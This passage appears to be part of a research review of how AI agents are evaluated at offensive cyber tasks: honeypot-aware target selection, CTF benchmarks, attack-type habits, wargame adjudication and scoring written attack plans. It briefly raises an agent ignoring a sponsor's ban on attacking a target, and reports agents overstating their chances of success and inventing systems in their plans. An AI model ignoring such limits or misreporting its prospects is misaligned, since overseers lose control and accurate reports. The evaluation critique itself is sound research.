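The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an AI penetration tester, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt contained specific clues for detecting them, and in 19 percent without that prompt. Reporting only the first figure would credit the agent with knowledge that the prompt's author supplied. Neither figure includes how often Rouxii mistook real systems for honeypots.

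Warnings affect people too. *Rouxii* (2026), the paper that introduced the tester, cites an experiment with 130 professional attackers of the kind companies hire to test their defenses. Those who only heard that there might be deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. A warning can therefore make an agent more cautious without making it better at telling decoys from real targets. Running the task with and without the warning, and counting both kinds of error each time, would show whether the agent got better at telling them apart or only became more cautious.

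### Spending a budget among real machines and honeypots

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to a full hidden-value task. An agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini faced a pool of 20 machines, 12 with real vulnerabilities and 8 that were honeypots. It had between $1 and $5 to spend on model use and had to break into as many of the real machines as it could, all of which counted equally.

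A formula chose the next machine, favoring those that seemed genuine and had severe vulnerabilities. It subtracted penalties for signs of a honeypot and for money already spent on the machine. The spending penalty grew when the agent was spending too fast. Xie and colleagues compared the formula with random selection and with dividing the budget equally among the machines. The table gives the average number of real machines taken.

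| Budget | Random selection | Equal division | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The agent could break into only four of the 12 real machines. On a scale where random selection scores 0 and breaking into all four scores 1, the formula scores 0.80 at $5 and equal division scores 0.40. However, each method was run only three times. Across the three runs at $5, the agent broke into a total of 11 machines with the formula, nine with equal division and seven with random selection, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the comparison.

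Ranking machines by severity alone did worse than ordering them at random. Among the 16 machines that survived an initial screening for honeypots, a random order put an average of 3.75 real machines in the first five places, while ranking by severity put only 3.00 there. The remaining honeypots must therefore have tended to look more severely vulnerable than the real machines. Choosing the highest face value in the five-target example was the same mistake, and it also did worse than chance.

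Avoiding honeypots can't explain much of the formula's advantage, because at $5 all three methods spent only about 20 cents on them. Knowing when to give up on a machine mattered more in this experiment. When Xie and colleagues ran the formula without its penalty for money already spent, the agent no longer had a reason to leave a machine that wasn't working out, and the average fell from 3.66 machines to 0.33. The agent entered no honeypots in those runs, so a test that counted only honeypots would have given it a perfect score.

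Because a formula ranked the machines, these results provide little evidence of how well a language model would choose. Xie and colleagues could test this by letting the model pick the next machine from the same information and comparing its picks with the formula's.

### CTFExplorer

In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) set out to test how agents choose among many targets at once. They took 40 web-based capture-the-flag tasks from six existing collections and ran them side by side on one virtual machine. The agents didn't know what the services were or which weaknesses they had. They logged each finding with a level, from identifying a service to demonstrating damage, and a grader compared the log with the published solutions.

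The study tested six models, and none found more than 11 correct flags. *Exploration efficiency*, one of the study's main measures, is the number of targets solved divided by the number explored. The last column shows this ratio recalculated from the other results.

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Targets explored | Reported efficiency | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 40 | 64.5% | 27.5% |
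| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 40 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 31 | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 40 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 29 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Gemini's reported 64.5 percent doesn't follow from the definition, because no whole number of explored targets would produce it with 11 correct flags. Rani and colleagues cite it as a sign that Gemini's exploration and exploitation were well aligned. At 27.5 percent, Gemini still leads, but by about five points over Opus 4.5 rather than 42. DeepSeek's figure would be right for 38 explored targets, but the results list 40. Rani and colleagues also credit Opus 4.5 with perfect precision, although one of its eight flags was wrong. In an appendix, they count 22 to 25 targets as solved by GPT 5.2, depending on the budget settings, compared with seven correct flags in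 the main results.

The bigger problem is that the agents had few of the choices the benchmark was meant to test. Every flag counts the same, so no target is worth more than another. The harness scans the machine, puts every service it finds in a queue and sends teams of agents to several at a time. Each target has its own fixed budget, so the model doesn't decide which target comes first or how to divide its effort among them. When a run gets through all 40 targets, as it did for four of the six models, the order can't affect the number of flags.

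Rani and colleagues also interpret deep progress on some services as a sign of prioritization. But an agent that spends equal effort everywhere will get further on the services it can break into.

The agents did have some control over when to give up. They could ask for more budget on a target, and the harness dropped a target that yielded no significant findings. In one setting that allowed up to ten agents in sequence per target, GPT 5.2 used about 122 of its 152 agents on 15 targets that it never solved, and Opus 4.5 used 279 of 296 on 30 unsolved ones. Rani and colleagues see this as evidence that models respond to uncertainty by adding more agents instead of rethinking. That may be partly true, but the harness would produce a similar pattern by itself, because it stops when it finds a flag and otherwise sends the next agent. An agent that gave up early also could not use the remaining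 budget on another target, so persisting did not reduce its chances elsewhere.

CTFExplorer would be much closer to a hidden-value task if all 40 services shared one budget, the agent chose the order in which to attack them, and the flags had different values that the agent could infer from clues. The existing services could stay. Without these changes, the results mostly measure how many web tasks each model can solve in this harness.

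### Habits in the choice of attack

An agent may choose a target because it suits the agent's favorite kind of attack. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied such habits in five agents, each attacking three web applications. In 180 sessions, the agents chose their attacks freely, and each combination of agent, application and one of four prompt versions was run three times. In another 450 sessions, the agents had instructions to concentrate on one of ten attack types.

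A program recorded the agents' web requests and sorted the attacks into the ten types by fixed rules, so the results don't depend on what the agents claimed to have done. Three experts who labeled a sample of 500 requests agreed closely with one another. Lim and colleagues measured how varied each agent's choices were with *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attack requests of type i. Entropy is 0 when every request is of one type and 3.32 when the ten types are equally common.

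| Agent | Most-used attack type | Share of attack requests | Success rate of that type | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Information disclosure | 25.3% | 44.3% | 2.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SQL injection | 23.9% | 29.9% | 2.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | Authentication bypass | 21.6% | 20.8% | 2.20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Information disclosure | 31.5% | 22.1% | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL injection | 22.7% | 22.8% | 1.12 |

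Claude's attacks were about as varied as an even split among six types, and Gemini's as an even split between two. The differences were consistent enough that a simple classifier could identify the agent from one session's mix of attacks 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Every agent had a higher success rate with some other type of attack than with the one it tried most. GLM, for example, succeeded in 20.8 percent of its attempts to bypass a login but 52.8 percent of its attempts to get the application to disclose information. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents' choice of attack is largely separate from what works for them. This isn't necessarily bad judgment, because one attack type may need hundreds of requests to succeed once, while another works on the first try and is pointless to repeat. The agents also had no objective beyond testing the application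 systematically, which is a good reason to try attacks that usually fail. Nobody can calculate regret without values for the different outcomes.

When the prompt named an attack type, agents complied more fully if they already used that type often. Compliance had a correlation of 0.53 with how often they used it, but no significant correlation with how well it had worked. Lim and colleagues call this "bias momentum". Differences in how many requests each type needs could explain part of it, because a type that needs many requests will make up a large share of them whether or not the prompt mentions it.

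Average success rates also fell for all five agents when the prompt named a type, slightly for some and substantially for others. The prompts covered all ten types equally, including command injection and path traversal, which almost never worked for any agent, so one would expect a lower average even from an agent with no habits.

Failing did not make the agents much more likely to switch to another type of attack. Claude switched after 53 percent of its failed attempts and 54 percent of its successful ones, and the figures for Codex and Kimi were just as close. GLM and Gemini switched less often after failing than after succeeding. Persistence can be sensible, since a tester often needs to try several variations of an attack before one works. But between 16 and 32 percent of the agents' attack requests belonged to streaks of at least three failures with the same attack type, and on a limited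 budget, such streaks would leave less for other attacks.

The habits also depended on the application. Lim and colleagues compared the mixes of attacks using a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical. On average, two agents' mixes differed by 0.05, while one agent's mixes on two applications differed by 0.22. On one of the three applications, changing the prompt made more difference than changing the agent. Lim and colleagues therefore don't claim that an agent follows the same pattern everywhere.

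Even a habit that varies by application could distort a test of target choice. If an agent tends to attack databases and the most valuable target happens to expose one, the agent will score well without weighing the evidence. To check for this, the evaluator can move the values and their clues to different targets between runs, leave the services as they are, and see whether the agent's choices change to match.

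## Scenario wargames and their referees

In a wargame, unlike a hidden-value task, the targets can fight back and the objective can change. Players describe what they want to do, an adjudicator decides what happens, and the opponent responds before the next move. Since nobody attacks a real machine, players can try almost anything that a real attacker or defender could, but the result depends on the adjudicator.

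### How a cyber wargame runs

A tabletop exercise is similar to a wargame. Small teams work through a crisis, such as a data breach, within a time limit. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes these exercises as much less demanding to run than technical exercises in a cyber range, and as relevant to less technical roles such as IT management. The teams work separately on the same problem, whereas a wargame adds an opponent whose moves change the problem.

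The bridge example could become a wargame like this:

1. The organizer assigns roles. An AI system plays the attackers, a second player runs security at the law firm, and an adjudicator rules on their moves.
2. Each side gets a private brief. The attackers learn that they have three weeks to find the bid price and that nobody must trace the operation to their sponsor. The defender learns that the firm can't switch off its mail while bidding is open.
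3. The attackers submit a move. They state what they will do, what it should achieve and why they expect it to work.
4. The adjudicator decides whether the move works and tells each side only what it would notice. The attackers might learn that a login works, while the defender sees a sign-in at an odd hour.
5. The defender responds, perhaps by resetting passwords or warning the other two firms, and the next turn starts from the new situation.
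6. After the last turn, everyone goes through the record. The players explain what they believed at each point, and they can dispute the rulings.

The organizer can also change the objective partway through. Suppose the construction company drops out of the bidding in the second week. The price is now worthless, and the attackers should stop. On a range scored by the number of machines captured, they would earn more points by carrying on.

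Political limits are also easier to include. For example, the sponsor might forbid attacking the law firm because it also works for a friendly government. This rules out what may be the easiest route, for a reason a network scan wouldn't reveal. The organizer can then see whether the agent finds another route, asks for an exception or ignores the order.

A defender who reacts is a less distinctive feature of wargames. AgentCyberRange has one in some of its ranges, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests that combine attack and defense. But a defender in a wargame can also take non-technical actions, such as calling the police or planting a false bid price. The drawback is that the adjudicator has to decide whether the attackers' login would have opened the archive, because the wargame doesn't test it.

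### Four ways to rule on one move

Wargamers have argued about the referee's role for two centuries. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgment instead, because the rules were too slow. Epstein takes the names of three of the main methods from a US Naval War College handbook. In *rigid* adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules produce a result that the adjudicator may change. In *free* adjudication, the adjudicator relies on professional judgment. *Panel* adjudication combines several adjudicators' opinions and can be used with any of these methods.

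Suppose the attackers try to open the law firm's archive with a login they took from the consultancy. They claim a 50 percent chance of success and give two arguments in favor (the login belongs to a lawyer who worked with both firms, and the archive accepts outside users) and one against (the login is a year old). A 20-sided die shows 10.

This example uses the rulebook from Epstein's experiment. A claim of 50 percent becomes a target of 11, and the roll gains a point for each argument in favor and loses one for each argument against.

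| Method | Ruling | Lowest roll that succeeds | Result on a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Target of 11, with 1 point added to the roll | 10 | Success |
| Semi-rigid | The adjudicator finds no evidence that the archive accepts outside users and removes the extra point | 11 | Failure |
| Free | The adjudicator thinks old logins often still work and sets the chance at 60 percent | 9 | Success |
| Panel of four | Members separately estimate 30, 40, 50 and 65 percent, and the median is 45 | 12 | Failure |

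All four rulings are defensible, but the attackers have the document under two of them and may have alerted the firm under the other two.

This rigid rule would be a bad choice for scoring AI players, because a player can make a move easier by overstating its chances or listing more advantages. A claim of 90 percent would lower the target from 11 to 3. In Epstein's games, players claimed an average chance of 58.5 percent, which the rulebook raised to 74.3 percent by adding points for their arguments and resources. Epstein notes that the Naval War College's rigid method uses data that doesn't depend on the player's claim, which would avoid the problem.

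### How much the referee changes

In an October 2026 preprint, Epstein measured how often the choice of adjudicator changes an outcome. The test used an AI-refereed game about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the game, seven parties, including the AI lab, investigators and a regulator, consider what the evidence proves. The game doesn't test attack planning, but its players make the kind of moves described above.

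Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the original die rolls and had other adjudicators rule on the same actions. Any change in outcome therefore came from the adjudicator. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Under free adjudication, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

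Two AI judges also ruled on everything again, which shows how often each one disagrees with itself.

| Change | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

As expected, judges were more consistent when they started from a rulebook's number, and the difference was large. Under free adjudication, running the same judge again changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's model. After allowing for the judges' own inconsistency, switching models raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm that increase.

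These rates matter more for a campaign than for a single move. Suppose a plan has six steps and each ruling changes independently at the rates in the table. If the same judge ruled on all six steps again, at least one outcome would change 16 to 31 percent of the time under semi-rigid adjudication and 58 to 65 percent of the time under free adjudication. An evaluator who ran each plan only once under free adjudication could easily mistake the judge's inconsistency for a difference between two planners.

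The overall success rate doesn't reveal this problem. A panel of four AI models from different developers changed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes therefore rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. In a competition between agents, such changes could alter who wins without making the game easier or harder on average. Epstein did not run the panel twice, so some of the 40 changes may come from the panel's inconsistency.

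Disagreement within the panel did not help predict which of its rulings would differ from the rulebook's. The two differed in 9.1 percent of cases when the members' estimates were close together and 10.5 percent when they were far apart. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

Epstein then checked whether four published findings from the game still held when the adjudicator changed. One finding, that the parties adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one repeat, where it held in eight. Another, that the next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in up to nine under other adjudicators, and the number changed every time a judge repeated the rulings. An evaluator who reports that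 an agent "reached the archive" should say how many rulings that result depended on.

The experiment doesn't show which method is best. Nobody knows the correct rulings, so a semi-rigid judge might just repeat the rulebook's mistakes more reliably. Isolating the adjudicator's effect required scripted players, who never adapted to a changed ruling. In a live game, one different outcome could change every later move. All nine games come from a single exercise, and the AI judges saw less of the game than a human umpire would. Epstein runs a wargaming consultancy and discloses that it could benefit from wider use of these methods.

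### Graded answers and game results

One way to score strategy is to ask questions about game positions and grade the answers. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,208 questions drawn from an online military wargame with more than 400,000 recorded battles. The questions cover reading the battlefield, understanding the opponent and deciding what to do. About 150 people of different skill levels provided a human baseline.

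| | Understanding the opponent | Deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring human group | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Least experienced human group | 77.9 | 45.0 |
| Highest-scoring AI model | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

Ordinary people beat the best model by almost 29 points at understanding the opponent, but lost by 15 points at deciding what to do. The two parts tested different models, which may explain some of the reversal. The grading may also have contributed, because an AI judge scored the decisions partly on clarity and completeness, where language models have an advantage over a person who writes a good plan in two lines. Nobody played the plans out, so the scores don't show whether the better-graded ones would have won.

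Yin and colleagues also had an agent play complete games in 16 scenarios. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu set the agent's objectives, and ordinary rules did some of the planning. The agent won an average of 19 percent of its games against the platform's red demonstration program and 63 percent against the blue one. Either the red program was a stronger player or the scenarios favored red. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless agents play both sides of the same scenarios against the same opponents.

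*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) scored models by their results in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Fixed rules without dice decide the outcome of every move, so the referee adds no noise. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model. Its score added up the years it survived, the territory it held (measured in supply centers) and a bonus for winning early.

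OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points and the weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, averaged 29.4. Judging by the totals, years seem to count from 1900, so surviving to the final year, 1925, would be worth 25 points. An evaluator comparing planning skill could subtract those points, since a model that does little except defend itself may also earn them.

Prompt wording had a large effect. The small model Devstral tended to leave its units where they were. When prompted to attack, it won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. Some of the improvement came from fewer faulty orders, but the prompt also supplied a strategy, as the prompt in AgentCyberRange did.

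Results also depended on negotiation and on the opponents. With negotiation, o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, but without it o3 scored 3.1 points more. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. Kimi K2 was aggressive toward weak opponents and much more restrained toward strong ones, so its record against Devstral may be a poor guide to how it would do against a skilled player.

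Duffy and colleagues' most useful technique for cyber tests may be replaying one important turn 30 to 120 times instead of playing whole games. This uses about an eightieth of the tokens. An evaluator could start every agent just after the law firm has reset its passwords and compare what each does next. This would remove the differences that build up over earlier turns, but it wouldn't test whether an agent could have avoided the reset.

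### AI players and human experts

*Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen, 2026) compares AI plans with expert plans from a real cyber exercise, NATO's Locked Shields 2025, in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's networks. Sarjakivi and Moilanen gave AI agents the same orders and asked them to plan the defense. Three experts who had led national teams then rated the plans.

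The best agent, which used GPT-5, got full marks from all three for its choice of what to protect first, the defender's version of target prioritization. The other agents invented some of the systems they were supposed to protect or left some out. An agent that also had a wargaming tool to improve its plan did worse because it focused on partly invented technical details and lost track of the full list of systems.

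The agents did poorly at allocating people. Their teams were 85 percent smaller than the human average. Smaller teams aren't necessarily worse, since the more successful human teams were also 23 percent smaller than average, but the agents' teams were far smaller than that.

The comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran each version three times and kept the best answer, although the quality varied a lot between runs. They also had to reconstruct the human plans from reports written after the exercise. Most importantly, the human teams had to defend their networks, while the AI plans were never tested against an attacker. The study is evidence that AI can draft a sensible list of priorities, but not that it can perform well in a cyber wargame.

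Other comparisons use political or military crises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* compared six models with students rather than experts. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round. Agreement on an opening move is therefore weak evidence of agreement over a whole campaign.

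AI can also play the opponent. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), human players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The AI had to weigh competing national priorities each turn instead of following a script. The institute concluded that AI can keep up effective pressure on human decision-makers. That makes it a useful practice opponent for human planners, but it doesn't show that the AI behaves as Russia would.

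An earlier game, from December 2023, shows how difficult a fair comparison is. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis in which one human team playing China faced a human council and an AI council separately. The China team, which could use economic, cyber and military tools, responded to each council's decisions. This was realistic, but after the first turn the two councils faced different crises. If one council did better, it may have made wiser decisions, or China may have responded to it more gently.

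Two studies from 2024 shaped much of this research. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues had five models act as national leaders and found that all of them escalated at first and that most took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which eight AI-run countries chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. One of the three scenarios began with a cyberattack.

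*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams simulated by AI models with 107 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what evaluators should check than of how current models behave.

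### Can a wargame produce a score?

Many wargamers would object to scoring players at all. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a professional working group on wargame validity, argues that the adjudicator is the game's dominant player and that the valuable output is the players' reasoning, not their decisions. On this view, the bridge game is useful if the organizer realizes from it that the defender might warn the other firms. Whether the attackers got the price matters much less, since a different umpire or die roll could have changed that result. Scoring the attackers on it would also invite outcome bias.

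The objection is convincing for the usual human game, which the same group plays only once because experts are expensive and know the scenario afterward. Lamparth and colleagues say that newer wargaming research uses large datasets to address small samples and findings that don't generalize. AI players make large samples much easier to collect, because an evaluator can start each run from the same position with players that have no memory of the last one. Payne cites an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in simple strategic games, in which models from different companies had strikingly consistent styles, something a single game could not have established.

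As with a simulator, though, repetition doesn't correct mistaken rules. If the rulebook makes stolen logins too powerful, every run will favor agents that steal logins. The evaluator therefore has to vary the scenarios, opponents and adjudicators as well. If an agent ranks first under only one adjudicator, its plans may simply match that adjudicator's beliefs about cyberattacks.

We also may not learn anything about people from AI players. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026), a commentary on nuclear games between AI models, argues that such games offer little insight into conflicts that humans control. This objection is weaker for a test of AI planning, where the evaluator wants to know how the AI behaves. But it still applies when AI models play the defenders, because an agent that beats them may have learned little about human defenders.

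Repeated play is most convincing for choices that can be scored before an adjudicator rules on them. Suppose an agent faces the same position 100 times with the sponsor's ban on attacking the law firm and 100 times without it. If it picks the law firm 70 times without the ban and twice with it, the ban clearly affected its choice of target, whatever an adjudicator thinks of the attack. The evaluator can test the effect of changing the agent's objective in the same way.

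For the rest of the score, Epstein suggests separating what a program can check, such as whether a player stayed within its resources, from what needs a judge, and reporting what share of the total the judge controls. If that share is 15 percent and the score is a sum of points, a new judge can move the total by at most 15 percent of the maximum. That could still reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

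## Scoring a written plan without carrying it out

A written plan lets evaluators judge an agent's choices separately from its technical skill, because the agent doesn't have to carry out the attack. It is also much cheaper than a wargame or a run in a range. But a plan can read well and still fail, so the evaluator has to know which defects each scoring method can find. Some methods are automated checks, while others depend almost entirely on a grader's opinion.

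### Checking preconditions

A formal check treats a plan as a series of changes to a list of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, which must already be true, and *effects*, which become true afterwards. Suppose somebody wants to read a document in a locked cabinet:

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the key from the desk | The key is in the desk | The person has the key |
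| 2. Unlock the cabinet | The person has the key | The cabinet is open |
| 3. Read the document | The cabinet is open | The person knows what it says |

A program starts with one fact, that the key is in the desk, and works through the steps. The plan is valid because every precondition holds when its step begins and the last effect is the goal. Without step 1, the check would fail at the cabinet. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses VAL, a standard program, to find the first action whose preconditions fail. A second program, Fast Downward, finds the shortest valid plan, so the evaluator can also count the unnecessary steps in an agent's plan.

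A common mistake in AI-written plans is to include actions whose preconditions don't hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve. The models failed to reach the goal in most cases, and this mistake was the most common reason. They also rarely recognized impossible problems, even after a warning that some might be impossible. Four models are a small sample, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reaches a much more favorable conclusion.

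A valid plan can still be useless. The program would approve the plan above even if the cabinet held the wrong document, because it checks the plan only against the facts on its list. Someone also has to translate the plan from ordinary prose into formal actions, and a translator trying to help may add the missing key. The evaluator can prevent this by having the agent write the formal version itself.

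### CHECKMATE

Precondition checks come from *classical planning*, which normally assumes that the planner knows everything relevant at the start and that every action has a predictable result. Neither is true of a penetration test, where nobody knows what a scan will find. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, describe CHECKMATE, a system that combines classical planning with language models to get around this. It repeats four steps:

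1. A program compares the known facts with the preconditions of its prepared actions and lists the actions that are possible now.
2. A language model picks one from the list.
3. An agent carries it out.
4. If the action had no predictable result, a program or a language model reads the output and adds what it learned to the known facts.

The program rules out impossible actions, but the model still selects the most promising of those that remain. On 120 deliberately vulnerable applications, 88 percent of CHECKMATE's attempts gained interactive control of the target. Its success rates were over 20 percent higher than those of Claude Code, the best existing system in the study. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CHECKMATE cost 53 percent less and took 54 percent less time. In one case it needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26, partly because Claude Code kept switching approaches.

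Better planning may not fully explain CHECKMATE's advantage, because CHECKMATE also had prepared commands for specialized tools that Claude Code tended to overlook. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by giving Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 such tools, and CHECKMATE was still cheaper and faster. But each target was a single application, so we can learn little from the results about choosing organizations or planning a route between machines.

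CHECKMATE discovers facts during the attack, but a written plan is finished before the attack starts, so the agent has to write branches, such as what to do if the archive accepts a login and what to do if it doesn't. A program can then check each branch under its own assumption. If the harness blocks impossible actions, the evaluator should check the plan before anything is blocked, or the model will get credit for the harness's work.

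### Running the plan on many versions of a network

A precondition check shows whether a plan could work, and a simulation estimates how often it would. The evaluator runs the plan many times on the network in the brief, then changes something the plan relied on and runs it again. Suppose two plans for getting the bid price from the law firm succeed at these rates:

| | Network as described | After the firm resets its passwords |
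|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Plan 2 | 65% | 55% |

Plan 1 is better if the brief is accurate. If the chance of a reset is *r*, Plan 1 succeeds with probability 0.90 − 0.80*r* and Plan 2 with probability 0.65 − 0.10*r*, so Plan 2 is better when a reset is more than about 36 percent likely. An evaluator who reports only an average over both networks has assumed a value for *r*, which readers need to know.

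Military researchers use similar methods. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates thousands of alternative actions for a battalion and estimates their results from field manuals, taking the opponent's position into account. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes comparing plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and showing commanders the phase where each advantage or weakness appears. An evaluator could also show where a cyber plan is strong or weak, since a plan that always fails at the mail server may need only one correction.

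Simulators often have wrong odds and unrealistic defenders, and written plans add another problem because they leave out details that a simulator needs. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a US Army planning tool that expanded a sketch of 2 to 20 tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. If a program like this turns "search the archive" into ten sensible steps, it has done part of the agent's planning. The evaluator should use the same program for every plan and, as with Incalmo, compare the results with those of a deliberately crude plan.

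### Forecasts that a range can test

An evaluator can also ask the agent for the chance that each branch will work, then run the branches in a range. This only postpones the attack, but the scoring itself needs no judgment. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the agent gives three branches chances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first works:

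((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163

Lower scores are better, and an agent that assigns every branch a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Three branches are far too few to support a conclusion. If the third had also worked, the score would have been 0.097.

*Blind Spots* (2026) describes a practical way to collect forecasts. The researchers showed each model only the task instruction, asked it five times for its chance of success, and compared the average answer with its success rate over repeated attempts.

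Agents often badly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. At that success rate, an agent that predicted 77 percent for every task would have a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50 percent. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work produced the best calibration, meaning their predictions came closest to the real success rates. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. This is mildly encouraging for written plans, which an agent has to assess in advance.

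Telling good branches from bad ones is a different skill from estimating their chances of success accurately, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) measures the two separately. Suppose an agent gives every branch that works a 0.9 chance of success and every branch that fails a 0.8 chance. It ranks them perfectly, but if half of them work, its Brier score is 0.325. This agent would try the branches in the right order but would probably persist too long when none of them worked.

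An agent can get an excellent Brier score by writing only branches that are almost certain to succeed or fail. To compare agents, the evaluator should have them all forecast the same branches. Each branch needs its own runs, including branches the agent wouldn't have chosen. The agent must also know who will carry out the branch, since a weak executor lowers the chance of success for even a good plan.

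### Grading against a rubric

No program can decide whether a risk is worth taking. For such questions, evaluators can borrow five criteria that US military doctrine applies to a proposed course of action:

| Criterion | Question for the grader | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would it achieve the objective? | It obtains the bridge drawings but not the price |
| Feasible | Are the time, access and skills sufficient? | It takes five weeks, and bidding closes in three |
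| Acceptable | Is the likely gain worth the cost and risk? | It would probably expose the sponsor |
| Distinguishable | Does it really differ from the alternatives? | All three options go through the mail server |
| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when and how? | It has no fallback if the login fails |

A grader must compare several plans to judge whether they are distinguishable. According to Kott and colleagues, a commander typically develops at least three courses of action that differ in their forces, main effort, or use of terrain and resources. An evaluator could likewise ask an agent for three plans to see whether its fallback is just the original plan reworded.

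Broad criteria leave graders a lot of room to disagree, so some evaluators break them into narrow yes-or-no questions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for mission analysis, the stage at which military planners define the problem before proposing courses of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for the resulting briefs. Some requirements concern facts stated in one document, some combine several facts, and others call for a judgment that the documents don't state.

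The best of 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. The 16 models in the main comparison met 58 percent of the requirements for stated facts but only 33 percent of those that called for a judgment. At least 60 percent of the unmet requirements were plain omissions, and under 2 percent involved content the judge identified as wrong. This is a good argument for a rubric, because a grader who looks only for errors won't notice what is missing.

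A rubric can also reward length. Without a word limit, longer briefs tended to score higher in MA-Bench (a rank correlation of 0.70). With a limit of 3,000 words, the correlation fell to 0.26.

Negative items subtract points for specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. This is sensible, but a single total can hide the difference between an incomplete plan and a dangerous one. Suppose a rubric has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and deducts 9 for a serious mistake. A plan that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) / 16 = 0.44, the same as a plan that makes no mistake but misses the 9-point requirement.

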